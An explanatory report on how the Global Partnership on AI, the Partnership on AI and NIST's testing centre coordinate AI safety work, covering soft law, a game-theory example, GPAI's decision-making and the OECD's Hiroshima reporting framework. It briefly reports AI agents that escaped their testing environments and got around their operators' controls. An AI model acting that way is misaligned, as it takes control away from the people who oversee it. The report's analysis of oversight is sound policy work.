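# The Global Partnership on AI, the Partnership on AI and NIST: how industry and governments coordinate on AI safety

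## What the three bodies are and why companies and governments use them

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the Partnership on AI (PAI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are three organisations through which AI companies and governments try to agree on how to build and test AI safely. GPAI is a partnership of governments, PAI is a nonprofit set up by large technology companies, and NIST is a federal agency for measurement and standards. None of them can order a company to do anything. They produce reports, guidance, test methods and test results, which matter only so far as companies follow them or someone with more power, such as a legislature or a large customer, requires them.

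### The three bodies

Canada and France proposed GPAI at the 2018 summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, and fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020. It is an arrangement between governments, and since July 2024 it has been part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, it has 46 member countries plus the European Union. Members include the US and India but not China. Government representatives meet twice a year in a Plenary, which approves the work programme, endorses reports and admits new members by consensus. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups may attend and speak but not take part in decisions, and GPAI cannot require anything of companies. A country that wants to join must adhere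 to the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles from 2019, show that it can nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. GPAI can require little else of governments.

Below, GPAI means the Global Partnership on AI, but lawyers who work with the EU's AI Act use it for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many different tasks. A "GPAI provider" in an EU document is therefore a company that offers such a model, while a "GPAI member" in an OECD document is a country.

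PAI has a similar name but a quite different make-up. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. PAI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities. Its bylaws require as many board directors from nonprofits as from companies, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, and the board approves every new partner. In July 2026 PAI said it had more than 150 partners. Those listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and xAI, which also build leading models, are not listed. Partners help write PAI's guidance, but PAI cannot make them follow it.

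Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now an agency of the Department of Commerce. Federal officials run it. It has no members, but companies take part by commenting on drafts, joining a research consortium or signing agreements with its testing centre. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is called CAISI below. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the centre as a place to find out whether a model is safe, and added, "we're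 not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

| | GPAI | PAI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 46 countries and the EU | More than 150 companies, nonprofits, universities and media organisations | None; outside organisations can join its consortium |
| Who decides | Member governments | A board with equal numbers from companies and nonprofits | Federal officials |
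| Who pays | Member countries | Foundations and companies | US taxpayers; CAISI gets $10 million a year |
| Main product | Policy reports and declarations | Guidance for organisations that build or use AI | A risk framework, measurement methods and model tests |
| Legal force | None of its own | None | None, unless a law or contract adopts it |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into building consensus about risks, setting norms and standards, helping people to apply the standards, and monitoring compliance. GPAI mostly builds consensus. PAI and NIST write norms and help organisations to apply them. No organisation in the table monitors compliance in the full sense, which would include the power to inspect developers uninvited. CAISI's tests come closest, because its staff examine the model itself and do not have to rely on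 the developer's account of it.

### Soft law, standards and tests

Lawyers call this kind of output soft law, meaning principles, codes, guidance and standards that are not binding in themselves. A recent example is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that each company should have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the one-page text contains no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The text also says that turning the commitments into law later may make sense, which is one of the main ways soft law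 comes to matter.

The accord lacks a technical standard, which is a document that specifies how to make, describe or measure something in enough detail that two people working separately get comparable results. Without one, two auditors could check the same company against different lists and reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. International standards organisations had begun to write AI standards by 2023, but Ho and colleagues found little oversight, certification or help with applying them at that time.

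A multi-stakeholder body is one in which companies, civil society, researchers and often governments all take part. Such bodies divide power among their members in very different ways. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped to establish PAI, says in the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* that its founders wanted balance between civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy in their conversations. PAI's board also reflects that balance. GPAI includes all these groups too, but only its member governments make decisions.

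Much of the safety work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose this label within a year as more capable ones appear. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model's abilities or safeguards before the public can use it. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares this with car safety testing, in which the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI cannot set binding standards, and outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

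Many of these tests resemble exams. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one from October 2026, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale restricts access to the questions because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure.

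Timing also matters because a test after release can still warn users, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model may already have it. Besides its pre-deployment evaluations, CAISI assesses models that are already public, such as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since June 2026.

### Why rival companies want a shared venue

Probably the most solid reason companies use these bodies is that they need common terms. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), PAI's chief executive, compares the present state of AI policy to regulating roads without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car. She has an interest here, since she runs one of the bodies that would supply the definitions. She is writing about policymakers, but the point holds for companies too. If one developer's "safety testing" takes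 six weeks and another's takes an afternoon, a customer cannot compare them, and the first developer gets no credit for the difference.

Shared test methods also save work. A good test of what a model knows about dangerous chemistry needs chemists to write and check it, so it makes little sense for every developer to pay for its own. Companies that sell in many countries also want shared methods so that they can test a product once and have every government accept the results. Ho and colleagues argue that inconsistent national rules could slow the spread of AI and that international standards could help. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so their argument is also a fair guide to what the companies want on this point.

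Reputation is another reason for companies to take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his company set out to make AI companies compete on safety, in a "race to the top". That works only if outsiders can see which companies are ahead. A shared venue can help them see this, but it can also make it harder. The partner list doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, so membership alone is weak evidence of a company's safety.

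Companies also expect laws to come and want to shape them early, an incentive they have whether or not their motives are good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies that have spent years deciding what counts as an adequate test will have a lot of influence when a legislature has to decide the same thing. Critics call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to suit itself, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's own lobbying for regulation has led to this accusation.

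The last reason is fear of being the only careful one. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

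### A worked example with two companies

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model. The companies and all the numbers are invented. Each must decide whether to run full safety tests without knowing what the other will do. The tests cost $10 million. An untested model costs its maker, on average, $30 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. If only one company tests, it releases later and loses another $40 million in profit from customers who would not wait. The faster company gains only $10 million from those customers, because it has to discount heavily to win them. In millions of dollars, the results are:

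| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder −10, Birch −10 | Alder −50, Birch −20 |
| Alder skips | Alder −20, Birch −50 | Alder −30, Birch −30 |

If Birch tests, Alder does better to test too, losing 10 instead of 20. If Birch skips, Alder does better to skip, losing 30 instead of 50. Birch is in the same position. Each will test only if the other does, and both would rather they both test than both skip. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

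The outcome depends on how sure each company is that the other will test. If Alder puts the chance that Birch tests at p, then testing costs Alder 10p + 50(1 − p) on average, and skipping costs it 20p + 30(1 − p). Testing is cheaper only when p is above two-thirds. If Alder initially puts p at one half, it skips testing, and so does Birch if it reasons the same way, although both would have preferred that they both test.

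A shared norm defines "full safety tests". Without one, Birch could honestly say that it tests its models while meaning something much cheaper. Suppose that agreement on a list of tests raises Alder's estimate to 60 per cent. That helps, but testing still costs more on average than skipping the tests, at 26 compared with 24.

The next option is public reporting, in which each company publishes, before release, which tests it has run. This would solve the problem if the reports were certain to be true. But a company that has skipped testing loses 20 if its rival tests and 30 if its rival skips, so it has a reason to claim that it tested in order to get its rival to test. Alder can work this out, so it should trust a report from Birch only to the extent that a false one would hurt Birch, for instance because an employee might leak the truth or investors might sue. If the report makes Alder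 75 per cent confident that Birch has tested, Alder tests, because it expects to lose 20 by testing and 22.5 by skipping. A vague report that nobody could prove false should leave Alder's confidence roughly unchanged.

An outside evaluator who can examine the model and the test records might reduce the remaining doubt and bring Alder to 95 per cent confidence, where testing costs 12 and skipping costs 20.5. Alder has to know what the evaluator checked, because it would learn rather little about Birch from a pass on an unknown test. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics.

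The example favors voluntary bodies because neither company wants to be the only one that skips. But if the faster company gains $30 million from its rival's customers instead of $10 million, skipping alone costs it nothing overall, and each company does better to skip whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Norms, reports and even perfect verification do not help here, since proof that Birch has tested only shows Alder that it can take Birch's customers by skipping. A fine or a lost contract worth a little over $10 million would again make each company prefer to test if the other did, but GPAI, PAI and NIST cannot impose one.

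It is unclear which game the real companies are playing. In an assurance game, a company that can commit publicly should go first, because its rival's best reply is to follow. Something like this happened on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "we will do the same" that same day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Promising access is much easier than providing it, though. On the larger question of slowing down, Amodei asked for coordination between companies and between governments instead of proposing that Anthropic go first. This suggests that he expects rivals to take advantage of a company that slows down alone. He also asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers, because competitors who set safety standards together may otherwise break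 competition law.

### Why governments want it

Governments use these venues largely to learn what the companies know. A developer has the unreleased model, the records of its training and the results of its own tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks, along with evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements give the centre early access to models.

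Governments are also short of expertise. CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reports, and a centre of that size cannot write every test or piece of guidance itself. In October 2026 NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, get around their operators' controls. Members of NIST's consortium gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. GPAI offers small countries similar help. For €20,000 a year, they get access to a community of more than 500 specialists, which few of them could assemble on their own.

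Governments also have aims besides safety. According to NIST, CAISI's job includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing US dominance of international standards. An American official at a standards meeting may therefore be trying both to make models safer and to keep other countries' rules light. The companies also have an interest in light foreign rules, and the centre needs their consent to do its safety work.

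## How the Global Partnership on AI makes decisions and produces its work

Governments supported GPAI for different reasons from the start. Canada first proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), every G7 country except the US backed the panel, and Canada and France saw it as a check on the free-market American approach. The US joined only in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The panel had to change its name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change.

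### The first design, 2020 to 2024

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with four working groups of experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two nationally funded centres organised them: CEIMIA in Montreal, and Inria, the French research institute for computer science, in Paris. The OECD hosted a secretariat for the governments.

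In 2023, for example, a project in the responsible AI group, led by the computer scientists Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi, recommended that companies release a generative model only with a reliable tool for detecting its output. The developer is in the best position to supply one, because it can build a statistical watermark into the model's text, or keep a log of what the model writes and check suspicious passages against it. The EU's AI Act, which became law the following year, requires companies to make the output of generative systems detectable by machine. The rule may not have come from GPAI, since the idea was already popular. In July 2023, seven companies had promised the White House that they would work on watermarking.

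Soon afterwards GPAI nearly lost its secretariat. The OECD hosted it under a three-way memorandum with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023, and the members failed to agree on a new one that year. GPAI (2024) does not explain why in its concept note on its future. The most likely reasons are disagreements over control and money, since Brookings describes trouble with both, but this is a guess. The members extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024, and eighteen of them formed a working group to find a more lasting one. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat elsewhere, or merging GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI and keeping the GPAI name. In March 2024 GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger.

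### Who decides in the merged body

In the merged body, consensus means in practice that a proposal passes if no member objects. GPAI adopted the concept note in much the same way. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that it say more about the expert centres. One member then asked for and got additions on the equal standing of members and on budget oversight. The Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement was due to end two days later.

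All members of the OECD and of the old GPAI joined the new body on an "equal footing". This mattered to countries such as India, which chaired GPAI at the time but does not belong to the OECD. That equality is limited, because only OECD members adopt the OECD's overall budget, which includes GPAI's.

| | Who takes part | What it does | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, with senior people from business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community | Gives direction, endorses reports, adopts declarations | Governments only |
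| Plenary | Government delegates, with the same groups as observers | Approves reports, the work programme, the budget and new members | Governments only |
| Steering Group | Interested governments, the same outside groups, expert centres, heads of working groups | Prepares proposals, about once a month | None |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists | Gives advice and helps to write reports | None |
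| Secretariat | OECD staff | Drafts documents and organises meetings | None |

Companies therefore have many chances to give their views. Business representatives can propose projects in the Steering Group and comment on drafts in the Plenary. A company's employees can also join the expert community if a government nominates them or the Secretariat invites them, and the concept note doesn't limit how long they can stay. Civil society groups and trade unions have the same rights, though a large company can presumably spare more people for monthly meetings. Neither companies nor these other groups can block a report that the governments want to publish.

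A single government can block a GPAI report, a new member, the work programme or the choice of chair. The US is home to most of the leading developers, and its own testing centre is charged with guarding them against burdensome foreign rules. A GPAI report that compared those developers unfavourably could be published only if the US government did not object. It is hard to know how often one country blocks or softens a report, because drafts are normally restricted to delegates.

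### How a report gets through

GPAI's concept note describes the route for a report roughly as follows:

1. A government, an expert group or one of the outside groups proposes a project in the Steering Group.
2. If the project fits the work programme that the Plenary has approved, the Secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts.
3. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
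4. The Secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary approves and "declassifies" the report, which means that it agrees to make a restricted document public. It can do this at a meeting or in writing.
6. The Secretariat publishes the report with the GPAI and OECD logos, and ministers may endorse it at the next Council.

The OECD's work on AI incidents went through most of these steps, though it began well before the merger. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Experts first discussed these definitions in workshops between July and October 2022, according to the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), and a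 dedicated expert group met six times to work on them between March 2023 and February 2024. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* names the group's four co-chairs, including Elham Tabassi, then at NIST, and Irina Orssich of the European Commission.

The group's next product was a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Advisory bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers commented on it, and GPAI approved and declassified it in writing on 13 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). That was almost two and a half years after the first workshop, which took place before ChatGPT was released. The framework does not require anyone to report incidents, which probably made it easier for governments to agree.

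The form has 29 criteria. Three concern the AI model, and two concern the system's task and how autonomously it worked, according to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The company that built or used the system can add what it did to stop the harm or prevent it from happening again. If French and Korean officials both record how autonomous each system was, a researcher can combine their cases and look for patterns. But the OECD lets countries tailor the framework to their own laws, and if two countries drop different criteria, their records will only partly match. The framework also hasn't settled how reporting should work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals differed and even conflicted in their design and aims.

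The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database compiled mainly from news reports. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 blog post by three outside experts, links to an October entry on AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that escaped their testing environments. The database can record such an escape only after it becomes public. To find the others, a body with more power than GPAI would have to require companies to report them.

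### Projects outside the consensus rule

Experts who do not want to wait for the Plenary can work under a separate label, "GPAI Associated". Through the Secretariat, they tell the members what they plan, and the members have three weeks to comment, but the Plenary does not have to approve the result. The project gets no money from GPAI's budget and has to use a different logo, so that readers don't mistake its work for the agreed view of the governments.

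The centres in Montreal and Paris run projects of this kind, together with a third in Tokyo at NICT, Japan's communications research institute. In May 2026 they gathered 75 officials and experts from more than fifteen countries in Brazil to look for ideas. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) gives the main themes as AI literacy, international cooperation, data sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity in models. These are reasonable aims for governments, but none deals directly with the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

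### Members and money

GPAI had 46 member countries in mid-2026: all 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined in February. Sada El-Balad reports that Egypt joined in November, which brings the total to 47. Egypt had adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI since 2021 and had attended GPAI meetings in Belgrade, Paris and New Delhi before joining.

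Besides adherence to the recommendation and suitable experts, the OECD asks applicants for a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights". Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classify GPAI as a club that screens its members by shared values, citing the references to human rights and democratic values in its 2020 founding statement. That description may have been fair in 2020, but it fits less well now that GPAI has admitted Saudi Arabia and Egypt, whose governments human rights organisations regularly accuse of jailing their critics. Either GPAI has become less strict about shared values, or its members give more weight to a country's adherence to the OECD's recommendation than to its record at home.

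There are practical reasons to be less selective about which countries can join. A record of AI incidents that covers mostly rich democracies will miss many incidents elsewhere, and Saudi Arabia wants to extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join Global AI Partnership* (2026).

New members bring in very little money. The annual fee of €20,000, down from €54,000 before the merger, applies only to countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget. With eight such members, it raised €160,000 a year in mid-2026. The OECD's own members pay for almost everything else.

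### What GPAI did in 2026

Ministers met as the GPAI Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Korea and Singapore in the chair. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) lists six projects:

- more data on national AI policies, computing capacity and investment;
- wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI;
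- further analysis of new developments, including AI agents;
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI;
- an AI Policy Toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- a study of AI's effects on agriculture and other priority sectors.

The reporting framework, the work on agents and the catalogue relate to the safety of advanced models. The rest is mostly ordinary economic policy. The list has no deadlines or targets, so it would be difficult to say at the end of the year that GPAI had failed to carry it out. Some of the work moved quickly. The OECD scheduled a presentation of the toolkit for 2 June, at an event alongside its annual ministerial meeting, and its *AI Risk & Accountability* page has a post on AI in agriculture from the same week. Neither shows that any government has changed a policy as a result.

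The New Delhi meeting also ended without a declaration, producing only a summary of the discussion, although the concept note had envisaged a declaration at every annual Council. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists four, the latest from Belgrade in December 2024. Diplomats often settle for a summary when they cannot agree on a text or don't think the negotiation is worth the effort. Nothing public indicates which reason applied in New Delhi.

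The Plenary held its fifth meeting in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member*, 2026). Delegates discussed AI governance, how to apply the OECD's principles and the future of GPAI's own work, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. In a session on the last day, the private markets investor EQT, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and the nonprofit Project Liberty Institute spoke about possible guidance for investors in AI companies. According to Project Liberty Institute (2026), nine in ten venture capital firms in a survey it helped to run saw financial opportunity in responsible AI, but they also lacked shared definitions. The institute promotes this kind of investment, so the figure deserves some caution.

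These accounts mention no decisions, but the Plenary may have made some, since its approvals often become public only when a report comes out. For example, GPAI approved the incidents framework in December 2024, but its publication date is 2025.

### Did the merger fix what was wrong?

Brookings blamed GPAI's early troubles on its structure, budget and mission, and predicted that the merger would fix all three. It published this prediction in September 2024, two months after the merger, before there were any results to base it on.

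The forecast has held up fairly well on structure. Nearly all the substantive work used to go through the centres in Montreal and Paris, and other members felt that the two founders controlled it. Now the Plenary must approve anything that carries the GPAI name, the members choose their chair every year, and the expert centres attend without a vote. Much of the influence over drafts has passed to the OECD's Secretariat, which writes the outlines and the reports. The centres still have some independence in the associated projects. CEIMIA says it intends to align its future actions with Canada's national AI strategy, which seems much like the founder control that other members complained about.

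GPAI's budget is more stable than it was. The founders had let members expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and governments found it nearly impossible to pay money to a centre that belonged to another government. Staff turned over frequently as a result. Money from the OECD's core budget avoids both problems, but it is unclear whether there is enough of it. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, and GPAI's concept note gives no total to compare with this. The note also leaves the cost of each Council meeting to the country chairing it, which may put off poorer members.

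GPAI's mission remains unsettled. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policies, but the US and some large European governments insisted from the outset that policy was a matter for officials and that GPAI should supply practical tools. By that standard, the project on detecting AI output went beyond its brief when it recommended a condition for releasing models. Brookings says the confusion led to "a dearth of useful outputs", but it doesn't count them.

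Since the merger, experts have had a direct route to the officials who draft the OECD's recommendations. The incidents framework reached officials this way, but it is weak evidence that the merger helped, because OECD experts had done most of the work beforehand and Brookings itself lists it among the things the OECD was getting right while GPAI struggled. The 2026 plan ranges from computing capacity to farming, which does not suggest a sharply defined mission, and the OECD would probably have taken on its projects anyway. GPAI mainly adds the expert centres and its members from outside the OECD, who take part in decisions as equals.

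### China and the rival bodies

China is the largest gap in GPAI's membership, and a single objection would keep it out under the consensus rule. It has built an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Gamal (2026) reports in *29 Countries Unite to Found the World Organisation for AI Cooperation* that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General in attendance. Guey and colleagues describe the organisation's proposed design as open to any sovereign state, with no test of values and an emphasis on economic development. In June, before the signing, they gave it one point out of five for basic organisational machinery, such as a budget and voting rules, and gave GPAI four. The UN offers a third venue, with a scientific panel of 40 researchers that published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay, and a Global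 Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. The OECD (2026) told the Dialogue's organisers that it wanted to help make different countries' approaches compatible. Compatibility would matter a good deal for safety, because Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and GPAI members' agreements on testing or incident reports do not commit the Chinese government or the companies it regulates.

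## How companies report on their own risk management to the OECD

A common definition of an AI incident does little for GPAI's members unless companies tell them what happens inside their organizations. The OECD learns about this mainly through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary public questionnaire about risk management. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all answered it, which is a good result given that they didn't have to. The framework's weakness is that nobody checks whether the answers are true.

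### From the G7's code to the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 leaders began what they called the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. That October the G7 (2023) welcomed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance and has 11 actions, which in short are to:

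1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what systems can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
4. share information and report incidents to others, including governments;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in physical security and cybersecurity;
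7. develop ways to show that content came from AI, such as watermarks;
8. prioritise research that reduces risks;
9. prioritise systems that address the world's greatest challenges;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Several of these can be interpreted very broadly. For example, a company that spends 2 per cent of its research budget on safety and one that spends 30 per cent could both claim to prioritise it.

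The code included no way to find out who was following it. In line with their Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 governments asked the OECD that year for a way to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. A task force of 17 organisations helped to shape it. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, so some of the companies helped to shape questions they would later answer.

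GPAI plays a smaller part than its closeness to the OECD might suggest. The G7 asked for the framework, and the OECD runs it. GPAI took it up later: at the Council in New Delhi in February 2026, ministers named wider participation in the framework among the OECD projects that they wanted GPAI to focus on. GPAI's members do not approve the companies' reports. Membership does affect who may report, though, because an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. That rule keeps out Chinese developers. It also keeps out companies in some countries that support the Hiroshima process, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, point out. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

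### What a company submits

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, each theme corresponds to certain actions in the code:

| Theme | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
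| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research on safety and risks to society | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Benefits for people and the world | 4 | 9 |

A company types its answers into an online form, at whatever length it likes, and confirms that they are accurate as far as it knows. Most of the questions are about whether and how the company does something, such as how it decides that a model is fit to leave development or how often it reviews its security. It must state which kinds of test results it publishes elsewhere, but need not include any results.

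The answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) vary a good deal in quality. The answer on testing before release describes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with "more than 100 external red teamers, speaking a total of 45 different languages", who had access to versions of the model for several months. These details are specific enough for a journalist to check with the testers or for a rival to compare with its own programme. However, the answer describes only the testing effort, and readers have to follow a link to another document for the findings.

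A later question, about how testing affects the way the company handles risks, matters more. OpenAI replied that important findings from monitoring after release "can be fed back into model update cycles, safety classifiers, or policy adjustments". That could be true of any company. One example of a test that delayed or stopped a release would have been more informative, but OpenAI's answer does not give one.

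Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to another website, the company's Transparency Hub, including for how it classifies risks, tests models and guards against theft. In one of the few full answers, Anthropic says that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, when they join. The hub may well be more informative than a long answer would have been, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Readers would then need a saved copy of the earlier version to see what the company said about itself in April 2025.

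### What the OECD checks

According to the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the report. They publish the whole report under the organisation's name, and the organisation must leave out anything confidential, which probably excludes some of the most interesting test results. Organisations that take part may appear under a "HAIP Brand", but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code.

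No other body has the job of checking the reports either. The OECD can privately ask a company for supporting information, and it can remove a company from the brand's web page if the company acted differently from its report or knowingly supplied wrong information. But somebody would first have to discover this, and the company's own employees are in the best position to do so.

In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, Alder had reason to believe Birch's report only to the extent that a false report would hurt Birch. A company that files a false report with the OECD could lose its place on a web page and suffer whatever damage a leak or a lawsuit did. It can avoid even this risk by being vague, because nobody can show that a statement like "findings can be fed back" is false.

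### A first round that is hard to compare

The OECD counts 25 reports for 2025, while Bogen and colleagues count 24. They stopped counting in late November, before the report from Infosys, an Indian IT company, came out on 29 December. Japan accounted for nine of their 24 and the US for seven. Canadian and German organisations submitted two reports per country, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had a single report each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized, and three had fewer than ten employees.

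The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60 for Microsoft's. Length had little to do with how powerful an organisation's models were. In the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and the one from Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, is 14. A school can take part because the OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that almost any organisation that uses AI qualifies.

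Bogen and colleagues, who work mostly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, read all the reports, ran a survey and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the framework. The survey got 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not its details. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the wider AI industry probably knows less about it.

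They found the reports difficult to compare because the organisations differed in what they described and in the role they wrote from. Thirteen described policies for the whole company, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, which put AI systems to use, while the others took a mixed or different approach. If one company describes a policy of testing every model and another describes the tests it ran on one model, a customer can't tell from the two reports which company tests more.

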